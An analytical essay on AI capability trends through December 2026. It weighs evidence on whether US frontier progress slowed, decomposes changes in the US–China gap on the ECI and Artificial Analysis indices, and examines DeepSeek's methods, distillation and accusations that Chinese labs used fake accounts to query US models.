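The public ECI records don't clearly show whether progress accelerated, either. If we split them at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the pace rises from 12.8 points a year to 18.2, also 1.4 times as fast. If we split them two months earlier, at GPT-5, the pace doesn't change. GPT-5 Pro was the record furthest below the trend line, so starting from it makes the later progress look faster. Progress may well have accelerated, but the case for that, unlike the case against a slowdown, depends heavily on Anthropic's internal data.

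### The pause after Fable 5

The summer pause in ECI records was not unusual. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the longest lead on the index, almost a year from March 2023. In the faster period since September 2024, o1's record stood for 104 days. The record later rose by only 0.3 points in the 103 days between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Fable 5's record lasted between 84 and 92 days, depending on which model ended it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis reported on September 1, probably beat it by a small margin. In Lee's scores, Fable 5.1 has 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. Fable 5 was 1.4 points above Sol in the September 1 table, so if that gap held, Fable 5.1 gained less than a point. GPT-6 Astra, which had appeared by September 9, scored 166 and clearly ended the pause.

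On the Artificial Analysis index, there was hardly a pause. Claude Opus 5 had already broken the record on July 24, scoring 63 to Fable 5's 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.1 then raised the record to 66, and Astra matched that a week later.

The autumn releases extended the recovery. Claude Opus 5.5 matched Astra in October, and Fable 5.2 passed both on November 9 with a score of 174. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names those two models as the top two on the ECI. That excludes Gemini 4, which had matched Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

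Updates to the index may account for part of the rise from Fable 5's 162.48. Sol's score went up by about a point between the September 1 table and Lee's comparison, and Astra's went up by another 3 by late October. Subtracting 4 points from Fable 5.2's score to be safe leaves 170, which is 2 points above the trend line for the model's release date. With that adjustment, the frontier still gained 7.5 points in the five months after June 9, or about 18 a year.

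Without such a check, a change in how the Artificial Analysis index is scored can look like a decline at the frontier. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 led the index in November with 65, one point less than Fable 5.1 had scored in September. The highest score to date can't fall if the scoring stays the same, so the scoring must have changed, and the two figures don't belong in one series.

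The US government's temporary restrictions on releases that summer may explain the pause better than a lack of progress does. Whatever its cause, the pause helped Moonshot narrow the gap in July.

### The best case for a slowdown

Progress can become harder without slowing if the labs spend more and more to maintain it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If that spending accounted for all of the frontier's 14 points a year, each new point would cost 8 to 10 percent more than the last. If spending then only doubled each year, the pace would fall to between 7 and 9 points. This is a rough upper estimate of the effect of spending, because better methods also contribute and the companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Still, slower spending growth could cause a slowdown without any change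 in the science. New AI computing capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold each year, already more slowly than the two companies' spending.

The price of using the best models gives mixed evidence. In June, The Decoder reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much to run for roughly 6 percent better performance. Fable 5.1 then gained 4 points on the Artificial Analysis index but cost 20 percent more per task. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in the November tests, according to O'Shei, and wrote almost four times as much text as a typical competitor.

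Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts Astra's cost per task at about 40 percent of Fable 5.1's. Astra also costs about half as much per task as Fable 5 did three months earlier, and it scores 4 points higher. So the labs are not simply getting smaller and smaller gains from longer and longer answers, as the earlier evidence alone would suggest. When a model sets a record at high cost, that cost is often a poor guide to what the same ability will cost a few weeks later.

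The ECI may also overstate how broad the gains are. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up in 2024 concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train a model on millions of attempts. Progress may be slower where nobody can write such a check. METR's work at Anthropic has the same limitation, since much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR has also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

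Results from real work support part of this argument. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high ECI score is therefore not proof of practical usefulness. But these results measure how capable the models are, not how fast they are improving. On freelance projects, where there are results from two dates, the success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months.

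The labs have also progressed at very different speeds. The table compares each company's best ECI score as of September 1, 2025 with its best a year later, using the September 2026 version of the index.

| Developer | Best score, September 2025 | Best score, September 2026 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18.0 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 |
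| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 |
| US frontier | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |

Google looks like the clearest case of a slowdown, since it gained only 4.1 points in the nine months after Gemini 3 Pro set a record in November 2025, a rate of 5.5 a year. That rate may understate what Google could do, because all of its new Gemini models in the table after February came from the cheaper Flash line. The jump to Gemini 4 in the autumn suggests that the rate did understate it.

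Anthropic's gain is as hard to interpret as Google's. Anthropic started the year 5.6 points behind OpenAI and finished just ahead, so some of its progress was catching up with a US rival. This may help explain why METR found a larger acceleration at Anthropic than across all developers. A single lab's pace doesn't show how fast the frontier is moving, whether that lab is doing unusually well or badly.

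The models' performance also differs by field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields that include law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. The paper describes Gemini 4 Neon as a big improvement for Google but still overrated, and Fable 5.2 as clever but expensive. GDPx was new in November 2026, so there are no earlier scores to compare these with. In a year or two, it could become a good test of whether progress has slowed outside mathematics and programming.

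Slower revenue growth would be much weaker evidence. Sales depend on prices and competitors as well as on what the models can do. Customers who switch from Fable 5.1 to Astra can get similar results for less than half the cost per task, so total spending on AI could fall while the models improve. Fewer, larger releases can also mislead, because they put fewer steps on the chart even if the models are improving at the same pace.

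### The verdict in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, there is strong evidence that the US frontier had not slowed. It gained about 15 points a year from August 2025 to June 2026, and on any reasonable reading of the scores since, it has risen at least that fast. A further acceleration is plausible, especially at Anthropic, but the evidence for it is weaker. The best remaining argument for a slowdown concerns work that is hard to check automatically, which has rarely been measured on more than one date.

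The verdict is very weak evidence about what happened after Fable 5.2. Even if the US labs had stopped improving on November 9, the adjusted record of 170 would stay inside Epoch's 90 percent band, extended at its current slope, until about April 2027.

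## Splitting the change between leader and follower

The pause in US records after Fable 5 might explain some of the narrowing in July 2026, even though the leaders hadn't slowed for good. To work out how much, compare each side's gain with a normal gain for the same period:

fall in gap = (normal gain − leader's gain) + (follower's gain − normal gain)

The first bracket is the leader's shortfall and the second is the follower's excess. The normal gain cancels out in the sum, so it affects only how the total is split between leader and follower.

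A fair baseline is a pace that both sides have sustained for some time. The US frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. By scaling01's July estimates, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, OpenAI 14.3, Z.ai 16.2 and Anthropic 18.1, excluding Mythos Preview. So 14 points a year is a reasonable baseline for both countries, although Anthropic was moving faster.

### Two windows with different answers

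The table shows the split calculated over two time windows, both ending on the day Kimi K3 came out. The scores are from Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026.

| | April 23 to July 16 | January 27 to July 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 84 days | 170 days |
| Normal gain at 14 points a year | 3.22 | 6.52 |
| US gain | 0.77 | 7.41 |
| Chinese gain | 6.33 | 9.11 |
| Gap | 10.71 to 5.15 | 6.85 to 5.15 |
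| Leader's shortfall | 2.45 | −0.89 |
| Follower's excess | 3.11 | 2.59 |
| Fall in gap | 5.56 | 1.70 |

In the first window, the leaders' pause accounts for 2.45 of the 5.56 points, or 44 percent. In the second, the US gained more than normal, so all of the narrowing came from China.

Both calculations are correct. The first window starts on the day GPT-5.5 Pro raised the US record by 3.2 points, so it leaves out that gain but includes the quiet weeks that followed. The second window includes the whole spring, when the US labs were advancing quickly.

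Moving either end of the first window by one day changes the conclusion. If the window starts on April 22, the US gains 3.9 points, above its normal 3.3, and the pause no longer explains any of the narrowing. If it starts on April 23 but ends on July 15, the day before Kimi K3's release, China gains 2.6 points, below its normal 3.2. The gap then narrows by 1.8 points, which is less than the US shortfall attributed to the pause.

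The choice of baseline matters less, but increasing it from 10 to 18 points a year still raises the leaders' share in the first window from 28 to 61 percent.

The split also does not identify causes. A follower that copies the leader slows down one lag after the leader does, so a follower that starts to fall short some months after the leader may have been copying. China did the opposite in July 2026, but the US pause had lasted only five weeks by then, too short for a copier to run out of material.

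### Choosing the window in advance

Between January and September 2026, the gap was widest on April 23. A window that starts at a peak will almost always show narrowing, and one that starts right after a strong Chinese release will tend to show widening. The analyst should therefore choose the dates before looking at the scores, and the window should be long enough to include several releases from each side. A year is a sensible minimum because a real change of pace takes a long time to show.

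In the year to September 1, 2026, the US frontier gained 12.5 points and the Chinese frontier gained 12.6. The gap was 5.2 points at both the start and the end of the year. Both gains were about 1.5 points below the baseline. An analyst who checked only the US would have found a shortfall and might have expected China to be catching up.

Even a one-year window can depend on a single release near one end. It helps to average the gap over many days instead.

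| Period | Average US frontier | Average Chinese frontier | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to August 2025 | 148.5 | 143.7 | 4.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 150.5 | 144.9 | 5.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 158.8 | 149.9 | 8.9 |
| July to August 2026 | 162.5 | 156.4 | 6.1 |

The gap grew a lot in the first half of 2026, but most of that increase was gone by the summer. From July and August 2025 to the same months in 2026, the US gained 14.0 points, exactly the baseline, and China gained 12.7. On this measure, China fell 1.3 points further behind over the year because its own gain was below the baseline.

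The US shortfall soon disappeared as well. Fable 5.2's adjusted score of 170 brought the US frontier's gain between April 23 and November 9 to 8.3 points, compared with a normal 7.7.

### What errors do to the shares

The result for the first window depends on four scores, each with a margin of error. If Kimi K3's true score were one point lower, the leaders' share would rise from 44 percent to 54 percent. If Fable 5's were one point higher, the leaders' share would fall to 32 percent.

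If the four errors are independent, the US gain could be anywhere from zero, since a frontier can't fall, to 5.1 points. The US shortfall would then be between −1.9 and 3.2 points, so there may not have been one. China's excess would be between 0.2 and 6.1 points. The errors are probably related, which would narrow these ranges, but the evidence that China gained more than normal is still stronger than the evidence that the US gained less.

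Percentages exaggerate the leader's and follower's contributions when the gap has barely changed. In the second window, the follower's share is 153 percent and the leader's is −53 percent because the gap changed by only 1.7 points. Reporting both contributions in points, with their ranges, avoids such figures.

Mixing versions of the table would also distort the split. GPT-5.2 Pro scores just over 152 in an older version of Epoch AI's data and 155 in the September table, so starting the second window from the old score would overstate the US labs' gain by two to three points.

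The follower's excess also includes anything it gained by preparing for the tests. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index may understate how far they trail closed models. This would affect the split only if Chinese labs increased their test preparation during the window.

### The autumn on another scale

The Artificial Analysis index shows that a change of scale can outweigh every other influence on the measured gap. On October 26, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was within 3 points of the best US model. The next day, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, and the gap became 12 points.

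According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), the new version raised the weight of tests with non-public questions or answers from 45 to 60 percent. It also gave four complex agent tasks 55 percent of the weight. Chinese models were weak on some of these tasks. In a test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent.

By December 8 the gap had grown to 18 points. The best US score had risen from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score had risen only from 46 to 47. That one-point rise may be mostly rounding, because Huxiu also describes the new Chinese leader, MiniMax-M4, as having caught up with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

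The six-point change after October 27 is real and measured on one scale, but nobody can yet say how much of it came from the leaders' extra speed and how much from China's shortfall. If a normal gain for those six weeks is 2 points, the leaders' extra speed explains 5 of the 6. If the normal gain is 5 points, China's shortfall explains 4. The new version of the scale is too recent to have a baseline for normal gains. The six weeks also include major releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all in November. Huxiu's comparison with a 4-point gap in January doesn't help, because that figure comes from an earlier version.

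### Dating the follower's progress on a fixed scale

Another test does not depend on the leader's recent pace. An analyst picks several scores in advance and records the date on which the follower first reaches each one. A later slowdown by the leader cannot change the dates on which it passed those scores.

| ECI score | First US model | First Chinese model | Chinese lag | China's time since previous mark |
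| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 135 | September 12, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 months | – |
| 140 | December 17, 2024 | May 28, 2025 | 5.3 months | 128 days |
| 145 | April 16, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | 6.7 months | 162 days |
| 150 | August 7, 2025 | April 7, 2026 | 8.0 months | 152 days |
| 155 | December 11, 2025 | July 16, 2026 | 7.1 months | 100 days |

At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes 130 days. China took longer than that to get from 140 to 145 and from 145 to 150, but only 100 days to get from 150 to 155. This supports the view that China sped up in 2026, and the US pause can't be the reason, because the US had already passed 155 the previous December. China still took longer than the US to get from 135 to 155, at 542 days compared with 455.

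The lag measured at a single mark can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.99 in September 2025, missing the third mark of 145 by a hundredth of a point. If the mark were 144.9, the lag would be 5.5 months instead of 6.7. Kimi K3 passed 155, 156 and 157 on the same day, but its lag is 7.1 months at 155 and only 4.4 months at 157.

Using every whole-number score smooths this out. The average lag is 6.1 months for scores from 143 to 147, 6.5 months from 148 to 152, and 6.0 months from 153 to 157. China's recent speed-up has shortened the lag by only about two weeks.

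The same method can test a forecast. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, with a 90 percent band from December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027. A Chinese model reaching that score sooner would be some evidence of faster Chinese progress, whatever the US labs had done in the meantime. The target would have to rise to fit the current version of the index, perhaps to 162 or 163 on the September table, because Fable 5's score rose from 160 to 162.5 between the two versions.

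Measuring a follower's progress on a fixed scale doesn't rule out indirect effects from the leader. A follower that depends on borrowing from the leader will reach later points on the scale more slowly if the leader stops.

### Several followers at once

A slowdown by the leader should narrow the gap for every follower, whereas a follower's own advance helps only that follower and perhaps those that learn from it. So it makes sense to split the change in the gap for several followers and compare the results.

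The next table does this over roughly a year. Each row starts and ends on a day when the follower released a strong model, so the table shows every follower at its best.

| Follower | Period | Gap at start | Gap at end | US gain against baseline | Follower's gain against baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | July 9, 2025 to July 8, 2026 | 0.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 | −7.0 |
| Mistral | May 7, 2025 to April 28, 2026 | 11.7 | 19.2 | +1.0 | −6.5 |
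| China | July 25, 2025 to July 16, 2026 | 2.7 | 5.2 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| Meta | April 6, 2025 to July 9, 2026 | 11.6 | 8.2 | +0.3 | +3.7 |

The US frontier did slightly better than the baseline in every row, so a leader slowdown can't explain any of these changes. The large differences come from the followers. xAI was almost level with the leader in July 2025 and then gained half as much as normal. Meta gained more than normal and narrowed its gap with the frontier.

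Meta and xAI are both American and can buy the same chips, yet their results differ more than we would expect if access to chips or distance from Silicon Valley decided who catches up.

By contrast, during the 2026 pause, from April 23 to September 1, the US record rose by 0.8 points instead of the normal 5.0. This left every follower's gap 4.3 points smaller than it would have been at the normal pace, regardless of the follower's own progress.

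| Developer | Gap on April 23 | Gap on September 1 | Developer's gain against baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 15.2 | 7.3 | +3.7 |
| Mistral | 26.4 | 20.0 | +2.2 |
| Alibaba | 12.3 | 6.1 | +2.0 |
| Moonshot | 10.7 | 5.2 | +1.3 |
| xAI | 9.6 | 6.3 | −1.0 |
| Meta | 9.2 | 7.3 | −2.4 |
| Google | 7.1 | 5.4 | −2.5 |
| Z.ai | 10.9 | 10.5 | −3.9 |
| MiniMax | 14.9 | 14.7 | −4.0 |

All nine gaps shrank, as expected when the leader does not advance. But five of the developers gained less than normal and would have fallen further behind if the frontier had kept its usual pace.

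The last column shows the part of each lab's gain that the pause doesn't explain. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all beat the baseline, while the three US followers, Meta, Google and xAI, did not. So the Chinese gain that summer didn't come only from one lucky Moonshot model, and whatever caused it didn't help the US followers as much. The table overstates DeepSeek's and Mistral's progress, because both released models within five days of April 23 and the window counts earlier work as new progress. If the window starts on April 29 instead, DeepSeek is still 1.2 points above the baseline, but Mistral has gained nothing. The table may understate Z.ai's progress, because it has no score for GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

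An earlier and much longer pause shows the same pattern. GPT-4's score of 126.2 was the record from March 14, 2023 to February 29, 2024, so each point a follower gained narrowed its gap by a point. Google's gap fell from 11.5 points in May 2023 to 9.3 in December. China's fell from 13.6 in September to 9.2 in November, and Mistral's from 14.4 in September to 5.2 the next February. The gap for the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models fell from 22.3 points in May to 14.5 in September. Several of these developers were new and would have improved quickly in any case, so the pause explains only part of the narrowing.

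The Falcon series stops being a useful comparison after that point. Its next model in the table, from May 2024, was much smaller and scored lower, and the table has no later Falcon models. The table also has no South Korean, Japanese or Indian models, so nobody can use the ECI to tell whether those countries gained on the US in 2026.

### Where the comparison fails

The missing scores partly reflect developers' different aims. Axios reports that Naver optimises HyperCLOVA X for the Korean market, Rakuten's model mainly serves Japanese speakers, and the Falcon developers focus on reasoning, Arabic and small devices. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. If the gap between such a developer and the leader grows, the developer may not be trying to close it.

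Followers also differ in how much computing power they have. Huxiu reports an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control about five times as much computing power as ByteDance's Seed team by the end of 2026, and at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. That implies about a sevenfold difference between the two Chinese labs. Comparing developers with similar computing power would be more convincing, but outsiders rarely know how much each developer has well enough to do so.

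Countries and companies aren't quite comparable either. The Chinese frontier is the best result from many labs, so one lab's bad year hardly affects it, whereas xAI and Mistral are each measured only by their own models.

All the gaps can shrink together even if the leader has not slowed, because a published method or a new generation of chips could help every follower at once. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that SpaceXAI (its name for xAI), Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai had all come within single digits of the top score since early June. A cluster of follower releases is a likelier explanation than a leader slowdown, since six new models had joined the top group in eight days. Five or six weeks is also too short for a pause to have contributed much. At 14 ECI points a year, the leader would normally have gained only about 1.5 points in that time.

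The remedy is to check the leader's own gain as well. If all the gaps shrink and the leader has gained less than normal, as in the summer of 2026, a pause is a good explanation. If the gaps shrink while the leader gains as much as usual, something else has helped the followers.

### A regression on a hundred releases

Comparing a few followers by hand relies heavily on judgment. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses regression to test whether developers improve more where they are further behind.

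Their theoretical model treats the leaderboard as a contest. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, and some developers turn investment into a given capability more efficiently than others. Each one then tries to maximise

payoff = average win rate against rivals − cost of investment

The win rate in each category depends on the difference between the developer's capability and its rival's. If returns diminish and a developer that is behind can still improve cheaply, the model guarantees that

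improvement in each period ≥ β × gap to the best rival

for some positive β, and all the gaps eventually close. This closely resembles the borrowing term in the mixed-follower equation, which also grows with the gap. But no developer in this model copies another. A follower can therefore make up a share of the gap each year simply because the early gains are easier, and that pattern alone doesn't prove borrowing.

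Raman and colleagues used Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 to study 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each, they compared the improvement in eight categories with the developer's earlier gap to its best rival. The regression controls for each developer's usual improvement in a category and for the typical improvement in that category in each quarter.

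The estimated slope was β = 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12, so a gap that is 10 points larger goes with 4.8 points more improvement in the next model. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

Part of this could be due to noise in the ratings. If a model's old rating was too low by chance, both its gap and its successor's improvement look too large. Correcting for this noise lowers β only from 0.487 to 0.480. Raman and colleagues also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and estimated the ratings separately from each. Noise alone produced a slope of about 0.10, far below 0.48, although these votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

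A large gap can mean that the developer's old model was weak or that its best rival was strong. The paper separates the two with a second regression:

new level = usual level + quarter effect + ρ × old level + δ × best rival's level

If the rival's level explained why developers closed 48 percent of the gap, ρ would be 0.52 and δ would be 0.48. The estimates are ρ = 0.36 and δ = −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12 for δ. So developers improved more after a weak model of their own, but a stronger rival didn't predict a stronger successor. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for δ is about 0.15, well below 0.48.

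The regression can't support the conclusion that followers don't need the leader and would keep their pace if it slowed. Its quarter effects remove whatever lifts all developers in the same quarter, including most of the general rise of the frontier. The remaining variation is mainly in whether a rival was unusually strong in one category, such as mathematics rather than creative writing. If a follower learned from the leader in every category at once, that would barely affect δ.

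The sample is also small. With about nine releases per developer, a regression that gives each developer its own usual level tends to underestimate how much of its previous level carries over, and so to overstate catching up. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the mechanism from their data, because competition and model development influence each other.

The paper also finds that the field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the Arena gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53 percent, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of votes. But on the ECI, the gap between the US and China was 4.7 points in July 2024 and 5.2 points in September 2026. These results can both be true because Arena measures what users prefer, so crowding on Arena is only weak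 evidence that more developers have caught up in capability.

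## Tracing where a follower's gains came from

By July 2026, China had gained about three ECI points more than normal in both time windows, but that can't show whether the gains came from Chinese labs' own work or from their use of US models. The source affects what a slowdown would do, because a follower that relies on the leader's models runs out of new material some time after the leader stops producing it.

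### Signs of original work

Six signs can help to identify a follower's own advance, and some are much better evidence than others.

| Sign | Strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New methods, described in enough detail to reproduce | Strong for the method, moderate for the score | The method may have added little to the score |
| Leaders or rivals later adopt the methods | Strong | Closed labs rarely reveal what they use |
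| First place on a new kind of task | Strong if no leader could do the task | Weak if leaders do it almost as well |
| Strength on held-out tests | Weak | Borrowed skills also work on new questions |
| Known training compute and data | Strong if they are enough to explain the score | Outsiders can check them only roughly |
| Progress continues after the lab loses access to leaders' models | Very strong | Access rarely ends completely |

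A good score on held-out tests rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the follower made its gains independently. A model that learned to fix programs from Claude's examples can also fix programs it has never seen.

Training compute allows a rough check with one formula:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on the model behind GLM-5.2, gives 40 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. If several labs get similar scores from runs of that size, less of a follower's score is left to attribute to borrowing.

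A complete loss of access to leading US models would be the best test of whether a follower's gains are its own. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. Chinese models kept improving after both dates, but Anthropic later said that Chinese labs had used thousands of fake accounts to reach its models, so the bans are weak evidence of where those gains came from.

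Most models are partly borrowed and partly original, because labs build them in stages. A lab might take its architecture from a rival's paper and its example answers from a US model, then finish training on its own tasks. A company can also borrow in one project and do original work in another. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Earlier that year, researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents and used the plans to train a smaller model, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It therefore makes more sense to trace each gain to its stage than to call a whole model a copy.

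### DeepSeek in the winter of 2024–25

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. The company earned its reputation among researchers through three methods.

The first is latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in May 2024. A model reading a long text has to store information about every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory. Latent attention compresses this information. In the version that Z.ai tested for GLM-5, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 2,048 for a common alternative.

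DeepSeek also improved the mixture of experts, an older design in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts R1 at 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active at a time. The router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Developers used to add a penalty to the training objective to prevent this, but the penalty could make the model slightly worse. V3 mostly avoids the penalty by adjusting the router's scores directly.

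The third method, called GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a reward. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training then makes the right answers more likely. Comparing answers within the group removes the need for a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing.

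To test GRPO, DeepSeek used it to train V3's base model without first training the model on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. This is strong evidence of original work. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1, but hid its full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply copy it.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't added them deliberately. Those answers may have improved V3, but they can't account for DeepSeek's methods, such as latent attention, which other developers soon adopted. In one quarter of 2026, latent attention appeared in 23 percent of the new models listed by hfviewer, a catalogue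 of open models.

### The cost of V3

DeepSeek put V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said in its report that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with the entire budgets of US labs.

The number of hours is believable. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours, each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a well-run job. The run used 2,048 chips for about two months, while press reports put DeepSeek's total stock at 50,000 chips of that generation, worth about $1 billion. The $5.6 million is therefore a fair price for the run but a poor guide to the cost of building a lab that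 could do it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly on trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before V3 for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by then. Amodei thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet and counted that as another factor of two, which makes the expected cost about eight times lower. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 should have cost about $5 million.

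Amodei also expected labs to spend the savings on better models, so cheap training alone wouldn't let DeepSeek pass the US. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argued for tighter chip controls, but later events mostly support him.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, R1 was 3.4 points behind the US frontier when it was released. V4 Pro was 12.5 points behind when it came out in April 2026, and by September DeepSeek had cut the gap to 7.3 points. If R1 had led to much faster progress at DeepSeek, the gap should have closed.

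Chinese labs also used more compute. GLM-5 took about twice as many operations to train as V3, and Kimi K3 has almost three times as many active parameters. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts this pricing with R1's role as a discount substitute. Moonshot claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain also fits Amodei's curve, since it is less than his fourfold gain a year.

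But a model can be on the cost curve whether its developer invented the cheaper methods or copied them. Amodei's argument is therefore good evidence against a sudden Chinese breakthrough in cost, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied its methods. He also considered R1 much less interesting than V3 as an innovation, which probably underrated DeepSeek. R1 gave other labs a working recipe for reasoning models, and that mattered more for catching up than the price of V3.

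### What distillation can transfer

At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. One common method has the student write answers of its own and then minimises

sum over all tokens of q × ln(q / p)

at each position, where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's. The student pays a penalty for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

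*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how much information this involves. The South Korean model's developers ran twelve specialist teachers on their own machines. The vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, so the probabilities take up almost 0.8 megabytes for every token of text.

A company that pays for access to Claude or GPT mostly gets plain text, about two bytes per token. It can train its own model to produce the same text, but it can't see the probabilities the original model gave to alternative tokens. US labs also hide much of their models' raw reasoning, which is probably the most valuable part. According to TechRadar, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 Chinese military papers on the subject, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning is much harder than getting it to produce the right output.

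The text is still useful. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. AsiaOne quotes a former Alibaba engineer on the appeal of this approach to labs short of computing power, which can pay for a difficult question once and reuse the answer many times. A US model can also help without writing any training text, by grading the student model's answers, which scaling01 counts as distillation too.

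Two controlled experiments in the R1 paper give an idea of how much distillation can add. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning in one, and on examples written by R1 in the other. The model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent with R1's examples. So a small model can gain a lot from training on the full reasoning of a much larger one.

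The other experiment was less encouraging for imitators. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Improving the underlying model helped more than adding examples.

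Neither experiment shows how much distillation adds to a model as large as Kimi K3. To measure that, a lab would have to fine-tune two copies of the same large model, one with outputs from US models and one without, and compare them on held-out tests. The effect is probably smaller than in DeepSeek's experiment, because K3 is far larger than the Qwen model and US labs show outsiders less of their models' reasoning.

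Distillation also can't give a lab a more efficient architecture or the chips to train a large model. Imitation alone is unlikely to make a student model better than its teacher, although reinforcement learning afterwards might. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### The accusations and the replies

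Anthropic published its main disclosure on February 23, 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports totals of 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the conversations to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to extract abilities from OpenAI's models, partly through third-party services that hid who was asking.

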